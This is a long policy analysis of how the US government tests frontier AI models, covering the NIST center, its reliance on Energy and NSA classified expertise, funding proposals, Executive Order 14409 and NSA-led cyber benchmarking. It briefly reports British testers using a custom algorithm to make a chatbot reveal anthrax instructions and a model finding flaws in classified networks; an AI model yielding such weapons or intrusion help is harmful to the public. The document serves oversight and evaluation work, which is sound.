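The harder objection is that the center works with export regulators and intelligence agencies. Commerce includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, and the June 2025 statement named it among the offices the center would work with. In 2026 Commerce blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the center seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. A company could conclude that giving the center a model puts it within easy reach of the officials who can ban it. The concern about spying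 arises because the NSA sits on the taskforce, which aims to share its findings with national security agencies.

Transformer's account also offers the best reply, though an awkward one for the center. It attributed the decision to a power struggle around the president, in which the center's evaluations seem to have had little influence. If so, testing did not lead to the ban. OpenAI's preferred fix is to write the separation into law, so that the center could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. A developer could also release its model without penalty if the center missed a statutory deadline.

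In March 2025 OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary and optional" arrangement, but in June 2026 it wanted Congress to require evaluations of the most capable models before release, once the center could handle them. Between those dates, CNAS warned that voluntary sharing would likely prove insufficient as transparency became more costly for companies. If testing becomes compulsory, a developer's willingness to take part will matter less. It would still affect the quality of the test, because a law can more easily force a company to submit a model than make its engineers point out the model's weak spots.

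### Making tests from different agencies comparable

Chris Fall, then the center's director, said in NIST's May 2026 announcement of the new agreements that "independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI." This argument about measurement is the only one that depends on the center being at NIST. OpenAI made a similar point when it listed metrology, the science of measurement, among the skills it valued in its government partners.

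Agencies that write their own tests can produce results that no one can compare. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each independent attempt. If a laboratory allows one attempt per question, the model scores about 10 percent. If another laboratory allows ten attempts and counts any success, the same model scores about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Testers also have to decide whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer, which tools the model may use, and how much effort to put into the prompts. Someone comparing a nuclear score from one agency with a cyber score from another needs to know how each agency made all of these choices.

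NIST has draft guidelines on making automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible, and a companion publication on the statistics. The 2025 AI Action Plan asked it to write guidance that federal agencies could use for their own tests. In its agreement with the center, Microsoft committed to developing shared datasets and procedures. An early product of such partnerships is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from the data company Scale AI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, October 2026). Experts selected the questions, which have both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale kept them private so that models could not memorize them. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the set. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent.

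DualChem shows that the center can help build a shared measure. It is weaker evidence for borrowing expertise from other agencies, because the center's partner was a private company. The Department of Energy has promised the center only the conclusions of its classified tests, and even a skilled statistician can't tell from a conclusion alone whether the answers were graded correctly.

Supporters can reply that the center doesn't need to see the secrets to standardize the procedure. A weapons laboratory can follow a published rule on repeated attempts in its own classified facilities. That would remove some avoidable differences between tests, but equal scores could still represent different levels of danger. A model that answers 60 percent of hard nuclear questions and 60 percent of hard hacking questions poses two quite different problems, and only the specialists can judge how serious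 each one is.

### What supporters take for granted

This case assumes that partner agencies will lend their expertise when the center asks. In her announcement, Raimondo promised that every member would, but the 2024 agreement with the Department of Energy is not binding. OpenAI wants agencies to be directed to help, which suggests that at least one supporter would rather not rely on that promise.

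The center must also know enough to ask for the right thing. A manager with no weapons background might request a hundred questions on nuclear physics and receive excellent ones on the wrong topic. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* described the center's scientists as experts in machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are better placed to frame a request to the NSA than to Los Alamos. Turnover makes this harder. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that staff had left, that one director lasted only days and that the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was running the center as acting director.

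Finally, a secret finding has to reach the developer in a form its engineers can use. In one encouraging case, the NNSA tested Anthropic's models for a year, then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from ordinary ones, at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into an automatic filter and tested it on invented conversations, so that neither side had to reveal secrets or customers' data. The filter caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use it made mistakes, such as flagging discussions of news from the Middle East. Anthropic's account credits the NNSA and the national laboratories, and does not mention the center.

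## The case for giving the center its own classified capacity

Someone at the center has to know enough about weapons and hacking to use what the partner agencies lend. People who want a stronger center see this as the weak point of borrowing. In their view, loans can supplement the center's own cleared specialists and secure workspace but cannot replace them. None of them wants Commerce to build its own nuclear weapons laboratory, but they differ over how much of the classified work the center should own.

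### A borrower has to be able to judge the loan

Federal procurement rules already apply this principle to contractors. Some government laboratories, including Los Alamos, are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organizations run for a sponsoring agency under long-term agreements. An agency that wants to create one must show that the government has enough expertise to evaluate the laboratory's work objectively. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposed an FFRDC for Commerce and named the center as the source of that expertise. The rule does not cover loans of expertise between agencies, but the same reasoning applies. It may apply more strongly to the center, which pays the Department of Energy nothing under their 2024 agreement and so cannot withhold payment if it is dissatisfied,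 as a contractor's customer can.

Suppose a laboratory tells the center that a model correctly answered 4 of 20 hard questions about a weapons problem. With so few questions, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. A statistician can calculate that range without a clearance, but she needs one to read the questions and learn more. The four correct answers might all concern one step that the model may have mastered, or they might be scattered lucky guesses. The graders might also have accepted a wrong answer because it was well written.

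Without a cleared specialist, the center can only pass on the laboratory's conclusion. It can't ask the laboratory to run more test questions on the step that raised concern, because it doesn't know which step that was. If it has to warn the developer, nobody on its staff can argue with a classification officer about how much detail the warning may include.

Clearances alone would not be enough, because the Department of Energy has not promised to show Commerce its answer keys. In-house experts would make the center better informed when it borrows Energy's expertise, but Energy would still control its secrets.

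### Who wants what

The most ambitious plan is a mid-2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. It proposed giving the center 80 to 150 technical staff, its own highly secure computing facility, and a director who could put AI threat assessments into the president's daily intelligence briefing. The center would use classified computers at the Energy Department's laboratories while it built its own.

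In May 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the center needed at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the 2025 AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a limited version. Even at $84 million, it expected the center to develop tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear expertise with the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy, rather than on its own.

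OpenAI wanted Congress to make the center permanent and let it hire quickly at competitive pay, as Commerce's semiconductor program could. It also warned against giving the center new duties before it had the staff and money for them. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), the company asked for more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was lobbying against compulsory government approval of new models. A well-staffed center that can only give advice suits OpenAI, but that doesn't make its request for specialists wrong.

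Transformer argued in July 2026 that the center had some of Washington's strongest technical talent but lacked money, authority and influence. It doubted that money alone would help, because no developer or federal agency has a legal duty to listen to the center. The analysis covered the center's general standing, with little on secure rooms or clearances.

The Federation of American Scientists' more recent memo, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published on October 9, proposes a different outside checker. In it, Mingyan (Iris) Liu criticized Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on testing models' cyber capabilities, for letting the NSA's director help set the classified standard and then decide alone which models meet it, with no outside check. That criticism resembles the argument for an expert center, but Liu wanted FFRDCs sponsored by the Defense Department to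 do the checking. According to the memo, which also appears in the Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the center had too little money and staff to complete enough evaluations within the order's 30 days, and the order kept authority with national security agencies, which do not include the center.

Liu accepted the center's weakness as a constraint, while the 2025 memo set out to fix it. Liu's plan is more realistic if the money never comes. But the research centers would be checking benchmarks written by agencies that sponsor them, and Liu conceded that the research centers are "not perfectly insulated".

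### What a minimum would cost

The published estimates buy different things, so they are hard to compare directly:

| Proposal | What the money buys | Start-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 | Enlarged center with its own high-security computers | $155–275 million | $67–155 million |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" center | All the center's AI Action Plan tasks, with partners sharing weapons tests | Not given | $84 million |
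| Institute for Progress, "limited" center | Basic evaluations and standards | Not given | $26 million |
| Federation of American Scientists, October 2026 | FFRDCs that test models against classified cyber benchmarks | $30–75 million in the first year | $20–50 million |

A minimum version could be much smaller than any of these. It would need a few cleared specialists, a secure room, an accredited computing enclave (a closed network approved for classified information) and annual funding.

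Specialists are the cheapest part of a classified capacity. The Institute for Progress put the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so ten would cost around $3.5 million, which is still more than a third of the center's regular appropriation. Liu roughly estimated that a program of 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 38 to 58 staff-years, or about two staff-years per evaluation. At that rate, ten people could run perhaps five full classified evaluations a year, or read and question a larger number that partners had run.

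Hiring those people is harder than funding their positions. The Federation's laboratory proposal noted that new PhDs joining AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that even expedited federal hiring routinely takes three to six months. Some of the clearances needed in a crisis are open only to US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

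Secure rooms are also in short supply, at least for contractors. On September 3, 2026, the Department of War announced a plan for about 50 mobile SCIFs (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026, *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* called access to secure facilities a major impediment for small firms that want government contracts. As a federal office, the center is better placed than a start-up because it can ask another agency for space, but it would then still be relying on borrowed facilities.

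The computing enclave has the widest cost range. The Federation suggested in a 2025 memo that 128 to 512 advanced AI chips could be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Security is the expensive part. The memo called for an "SL-5" facility with no connection to outside networks. SL-5 is the highest level in a RAND scheme for protecting model weights and is meant to withstand attacks by foreign governments. Construction would start 12 to 18 months into the plan. The Federation argued that without such a facility, the center could not safely hold developers' weights, which some evaluations require.

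The center could manage with much less if it only wanted to read partners' questions, run a few tests of its own and check the grading. It could rent space in an accredited commercial cloud, an option OpenAI's paper allowed, but a developer might refuse to put its weights there.

### What Congress has offered

No statute establishes the center. One commerce secretary created it and another renamed it, so a future secretary could close it. That makes it hard to recruit specialists away from stable jobs or to sign a long lease on a secure building.

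The bill that has advanced furthest in 2026 is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the vote was unanimous. The bill would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the center needed closer to $100 million and offered an amendment for that amount, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact figure. Transformer gave a more procedural explanation, that a House rule holds such bills to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center.

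Obernolte had proposed the larger sum in an earlier draft, which he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also override some state AI laws, and Transformer judged that this left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

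Both figures are authorizations, which permit spending but do not provide the money. That comes from separate appropriations bills, which had given the center $10 million a year for three years. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, close to what the Institute for Progress said a limited center would cost. It prepared that request before Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Washington.

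None of these bills, as reporters described them, sets aside money for cleared staff or a secure facility. Two senators from each party introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on February 26, 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the bill would widen federal authority to hire AI experts and require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. But the tests would take place in a joint program of NIST, Energy and the National Science Foundation that draws on Energy's laboratories, FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports. A statute would make those laboratories' help more dependable than an agreement Energy can leave on 30 days' notice.

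The House bill also orders a study of moving the center out of NIST, to another Commerce office or to its own agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State departments, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. A move to Energy would put the center in the same department as the nuclear weapons laboratories and much of the classified computing it needs. The NSA's hacking expertise would still be in another department, and companies would be giving their models to an agency that builds nuclear weapons.

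### The British comparison

Advocates of a bigger center usually point to Britain, whose AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year (about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound) and more than 100 technical staff.

Reports of the funding gap differ mainly because they count the center's money differently. Transformer said the British institute had almost six times the center's funding. It put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million by adding the $10 million appropriation to half of a $10 million loan, which the center received over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal account for upgrading agencies' technology. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million and put the center's budget at about an eighth of the institute's. The institute's own figure makes it closer to a ninth, so the AP probably used a lower British total or an older exchange rate.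 The Federation's 2025 estimate of one-tenth dates from when Britain's best-known figure was its initial £100 million.

The higher ratio better reflects the lasting gap because the loan will run out. The ratio would fall to a little over three to one if Congress granted the $27 million request. The gap is far wider relative to the size of each government's budget. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain on that measure.

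The British institute also has more than three times the center's staff, according to Transformer, and many of them came from the leading AI companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, described four of its experts using a custom algorithm to get a chatbot to reveal how to make anthrax. Transformer also said the institute has more influence in government than the center does. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, and in September 2025 it appointed a former GCHQ chief AI officer as interim director. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

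Transformer found that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable, documents in which developers report their safety tests, each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the center. This is consistent with the better-funded British team finding more, but developers choose what to include in these cards, and a classified finding would not appear in a public one. In 2025 both companies credited the center with useful discoveries, including the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

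The comparison with the British institute is a weaker argument for classified capacity than its advocates imply. The institute could have raised its money, hired its staff and found the flaws it publicly reported without a secure room. Its ties to GCHQ are closer to successful borrowing, helped by a former insider who knows whom to ask.

### Duplication, delay and secrecy

One objection is that Energy and the NSA already do this work, and that a measurement agency should not imitate them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in January 2026 that the center should concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). In July he told the same committee that the center needed more resources to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" testing models. The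 two statements are compatible if testing is part of writing good standards, but the second supports hiring specialists much more strongly.

The duplication argument is strongest against the Federation's 2025 plan, which includes a separate secure facility, and much weaker against ten cleared reviewers. A bank that hires an outside auditor still needs someone who can read the accounts, and that person doesn't duplicate the auditor's work.

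Delay is a more serious problem. The Federation wanted its enlarged center fully working by early 2027, but that plan depended on starting in mid-2025 with money that Congress did not provide. The official record of a March 2026 meeting on contractors' security clearances includes a complaint that decisions were taking longer (NISPPAC, 2026). Choosing the research-center route would not avoid the delay, because recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up. The center can save time by hiring people who already hold clearances, as its 2026 job notices required, but other agencies and contractors want them too. So for at least the first year or two, an expanded center would depend on its partners almost as much as the present one does.

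Classified work could also make the center less open. Outside researchers value the center because it publishes its methods, which lets them look for flaws. Staff with access to intelligence must generally submit related writing for review before publishing it, and a cautious reviewer will tend to refuse. An office that holds secrets must also control visitors and devices, which makes it harder to host academics. Advocates can reply that the center could confine classified work to a small team.

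Events in June 2026 also weaken this objection. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House that month about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The center had no publicly known classified facility at the time, and staying out of secret work had not protected its freedom to publish.

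## The case for testing led by the national-security agencies

In the spring of 2026, some White House officials instead favored having the agencies that already hold the secrets run the classified tests themselves. Commerce would then not need to borrow weapons experts or have a secure room built for it.

### The spring 2026 dispute

On May 11, the Washington Post was the first to report that the administration was sharply split over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating AI models (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). The article relied on anonymous sources, one of whom called the contest between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight". According to Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had proposed an evaluation center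 inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, but Commerce officials resisted.

Anthropic's Mythos model had made the question urgent. Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports, citing several people, that the NSA was already testing the model. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" to deny spy agencies early access to the most capable hacking tools. He also thought Commerce should have a role.

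Commerce suffered the first visible setback when its May 5 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from its website, three days later by Uren's account. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) confirmed that the page was gone. In June, a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order.

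The Next Web identified a third faction of pro-industry officials and advisers who worried that any testing regime would slow releases. In May, Trump called off a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. That draft had asked developers for 90 days of early access. The venture capitalist David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, got the period cut to 30 days and kept the arrangement voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The final order gave security officials control of the tests but limited what the testers could demand, as the industry's allies had wanted.

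### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2, 2026. Section 3 of the order gave three departments until August 1 to build a classified benchmarking process and design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit models. The benchmarking process had to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold for a covered frontier model.

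| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and design the framework | Treasury; the Department of War, through the NSA's director; Homeland Security, through CISA's director |
| Give advice on that work | The White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director; the president's science adviser; Commerce, through NIST's director |
| Make the determination | The NSA's director |
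| Give advice on the determination | The national cyber director; the science adviser; CISA's director; other War Department representatives |

Treasury has no obvious expertise in testing AI models. It is probably listed first because of the influence of its secretary, Scott Bessent, who had pushed alongside Cairncross to give security more weight in model evaluation.

The NSA director's power is less clear than most accounts suggest. The sentence in the order that grants it refers to "such a determination", and the determination just described is the threshold score at which a model should get the label. Defense One and Breaking Defense both took the sentence to mean that he also decides which individual models qualify. That is the natural way for the system to work, since somebody has to compare each model with the secret threshold. But a developer's lawyer could argue that the order lets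 the director set the threshold without settling who applies it.

The order makes the three departments jointly responsible for developing and maintaining the process, but it does not name an agency to run the benchmark on a particular model.

For covered models, a developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, which are companies that get a model early, for instance to repair critical infrastructure. Under the text, the 30 days end before public release whenever a developer begins with a limited release, although news reports have often described them as running up to public release. The framework was to spell out the conditions on access, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The agencies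 share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Section 3 of the order also bars anyone from treating it as authority for a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. It does not affect the powers officials have under other laws, such as export controls.

The order mentions NIST once, as the channel through which Commerce gives advice on the benchmark and the framework. It gives NIST no listed part in the determination and does not mention the center. The order did not cancel the center's agreements with developers or forbid it to test for hacking ability. The Journal reported that the center was still evaluating models internally, although officials had told it to stop publishing. Some officials were upset because they thought the order had directed a new group to do the center's existing work. They had a point about the overlap, since the center already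 had a cyber team and agreements with the main developers, and had completed more than 40 evaluations.

### The memorandum that replaced Biden's

In the same week, Trump issued a second document that got less attention but did more to change the center's position. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's October 2024 memorandum, National Security Memorandum-25, "and associated guidance". The administration's stated reason, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), was that Biden's memorandum had burdened the government's adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and fostered dependence on single vendors.

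The 2024 assignments no longer have the force of presidential orders. They included the Energy Department's duty to evaluate models for nuclear risks and report to the president each year, the roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests, the rule that agencies share results with the center within 30 days, and the center's status as the main government contact for AI developers. The center now serves as that contact under Lutnick's June 2025 statement and the 2025 AI Action Plan, neither of which binds other departments.

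The new memorandum has no replacement for most of this. Its public text is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly, and it does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological tests of commercial models. The Energy Department can still run such tests under its own legal authority, and its 2024 agreement with Commerce, signed before Biden's memorandum, continues under its own terms. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain assignments.

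Commerce is not among the memorandum's fourteen or so addressees. The testing tasks in it went to the security agencies:

- Within 90 days, White House officials were to draw up a roadmap for secure computing, including an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money.
- Within 120 days, War, Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA were to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises.
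- Within 120 days, the NSA's director and the director of national intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

The last task is easy to confuse with the benchmark in the executive order. It concerns whether an AI system the government wants to use is reliable and secure, while the benchmark measures how dangerous a commercial model might be in an attacker's hands. A model could be reliable and secure enough for government use and still be dangerous if an attacker used it.

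The partnerships also weaken the idea of a single point of contact. Four parts of the government now have instructions to approach AI companies about security, and they must coordinate only "when practicable".

### From the order to a working program

A White House official said the framework was finished by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On August 4, officials previewed it for companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Three sources told Axios that only companies in the process would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The document was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed what outsiders could not establish about it. The public information about it comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

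Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk, but does not clearly define the last two terms. The order instead used a score on a cyber benchmark, regardless of whether the model was open or closed. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, and that various administration officials, rather than one agency, would run the review. If that is accurate, the NSA has less control in practice than the order allows.

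For a security program, the framework's oddest feature is that it excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company can patch or withdraw a closed model if a test goes badly, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have copied, so early warning is most useful for open-weight models. The administration had a commercial reason to leave them out. On the day of the briefings, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Officials also told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

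The exclusion matters less for Chinese models, which a voluntary American program would not have received before release. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework works because companies want to be in Washington's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. An agency can also test an open model after release without asking permission, as the center did before publishing its evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

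On August 27, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, described the agency's aim more broadly than the order does. "We want access to all the models," he said at an industry event in Maryland, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He did not name any companies or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model. Access could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy on government computers, or trying it against classified networks. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not show that the pre-release program was working yet. Around the same time, a White House official told KEYT that the administration was still working with industry on implementation.

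Better evidence came in September, when Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He also stressed the importance of working with the "safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, which suggests that the center took some part. Neither OpenAI nor the government has to publish what the reviewers found.

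### Why the holders of the secrets might test best

The officials who wanted this arrangement mostly argued for it in private. The public case comes from lawmakers, commentators and the design of the order.

The most obvious reason for the national-security agencies to lead testing is their expertise. Uren thought the cyber director's proposal made "a lot of sense" because the intelligence agencies know cybersecurity and AI well, and Himes called the NSA the place "where our real computational brains are". Senator Budd's office praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a letter that defended the center. When NIST borrows expertise, an NSA specialist has to explain to a colleague at Commerce why one intrusion technique matters and another is routine, and some of that knowledge can be lost. This doesn't happen if the specialist designs and grades the test. That arrangement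 also answers the worry that the center might not know enough to request the right test.

The agencies' secure systems matter as much as their people. In June an official told AP that Anthropic had worked with intelligence agencies to test Mythos on highly sensitive government computers, and that the model identified vulnerabilities within hours (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had earlier claimed at a hearing that Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly every classified system the government has, citing General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. The official's account is more cautious, because finding a flaw within hours does not mean the model could exploit it in that time.

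On either account, a measurement office could not have run this test. Only the owner of a classified network can let someone attack it, and an examiner learns more from a real network than from a practice target with one planted flaw. The security agencies are also better placed to get the necessary computers if the secret $9 billion chip request goes through (New York Times, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But Anthropic and the agencies arranged the Mythos test through Project Glasswing, the company's own program for finding flaws in critical software, months before the framework was ready. The test is good evidence that the NSA can host a demanding test, but weaker evidence that it needed to take over testing models for everyone else.

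The third advantage is speed, which matters because of the time limit. A single agency can run a test without requesting help from other agencies, borrowing staff or arguing over who may read the answer key. The Federation of American Scientists memo on the order implies two staff-years per evaluation, so finishing in 30 days would take about 24 people working full time, all of them cleared from the first day. The NSA could presumably find them more easily than the center. Cairncross made a related argument for flexibility when he said that any conventional regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was adopted. The reported review by an assortment of officials reduces this advantage, since each added office brings its own schedule and lawyers.

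Finally, fewer people would see the benchmark. Every agency that borrows a set of secret questions needs its own copy, which could be stolen. Questions that never leave the NSA's systems should also stay out of training data. If the threshold is secret too, a developer can't tune a model to score just below it.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called a government test that measures when a model becomes dangerous a "sturdier foundation" than Biden's 2023 order. Biden's reporting rule depended on how much computing went into training a model. That number is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and a smaller model trained cleverly could be better at hacking than a larger one. This argument supports testing models directly, whoever does it, so it applies equally to a benchmark built at NIST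 with hackers borrowed from other agencies.

### Other kinds of weapon

Uren accepted the case for involving the intelligence agencies but objected to letting them own model assessment, because AI companies also worry about biological and chemical weapons, which are "not exactly the expertise" the NSA has. The order's benchmark likewise covers only cyber capabilities. At almost the same time, Trump's memorandum withdrew the plan for classified chemical and biological tests. Together, the two documents strengthened the government's mandate to test for hacking and weakened its mandate to test for everything else. The gap matters in practice. In September, CBS News reported, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that might have led to biological weapons.

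Defenders can point to the framework's reported definition, which refers to national security risks in general and could include biology, but outsiders do not know whether officials have written any biological tests. A more convincing reply is that each agency could test the subject whose secrets it keeps. Nuclear tests would then belong in the Energy Department's laboratories, where some lawmakers have talked of moving the whole center. The plan is harder to apply to biology because no single agency holds most of the relevant secrets, and Biden's memorandum had spread the work across several. The government would also lose the single point of contact and the comparable scores that a hub is supposed to provide.

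### A label that companies cannot contest

On the day of the signing, Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, pointed out that only part of the program is voluntary. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He said the NSA applies the label using a benchmark the company can't see. A company that thought the NSA had made a mistake would not know what to dispute, and the order provides no appeal.

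One answer is that the label does nothing by itself. Section 3 rules out licensing, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a president from creating a permit system without a statute. That is right on paper, since a developer can decline to submit a covered model and start selling it the next day.

Critics on both the right and the left answered that the word "voluntary" was already misleading. Ten days after the signing, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all its customers to comply. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator who had predicted at the signing that the order would amount to involuntary licensing cited this and a government request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. *The Trump Administration Has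 Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, takes the same view of the August framework.

The two cases show that the government has ways to hold back a model outside the order's framework, which did not exist in June. The Anthropic restrictions came out of an export-control dispute, and the government later lifted them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July. A secret finding by the NSA could give officials a reason to use those other methods, so the lack of an appeal matters even if the label has no legal effect of its own.

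The Federation's memo proposed independent assessors for the benchmark. It also proposed that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The order has no such criteria, so a hospital network or software firm that wants early access cannot know how to qualify. Published criteria would help such organizations without revealing any test questions, but a developer that disputes a label would still have nowhere to take its complaint.

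### A tester with its own uses for the model

The NSA both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. Learning that a model can find a certain kind of software flaw helps both those defending the software and those planning to attack it. Current and former officials told the New York Times, in a report that Defense One summarized in August, that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

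Both presidential documents encourage this mixture of testing and use. The order calls for early access so that the government can assess risk, while the memorandum directs the same agencies to give security staff the most advanced models "without delay". Himes argued for early access to give the NSA good hacking tools, which is a different purpose from checking whether the public would be safe. An agency that wants to use a model also has a reason to want the model's flaws unreported and its abilities kept secret.

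There are some protections. The order lets developers negotiate limits on "use", so a contract could forbid the NSA to run a test copy in its operations, though the terms are confidential. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by Treasury with help from the NSA and CISA, to find software vulnerabilities and get them patched. An interagency review that predates the current dispute, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence use, and Commerce has a seat on it. That process was written for ordinary software, and it is unclear whether it covers a weakness in an AI model's safeguards. Kosiba said that humans would "double-, triple-check" the agency's use of AI for compliance with the law, but a foreign customer of the model would worry about spying that is lawful.

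Developers have to weigh this alongside their other dealings with the Department of War, the NSA's parent. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift restrictions on some military uses, and the two sides went to court. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year that can cover "test and evaluation arrangements". The NSA still worked with Anthropic under exceptions, which suggests that a developer and a security agency can cooperate on testing during a legal dispute. But the NSA did not fully control the relationship, and parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 when the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June.

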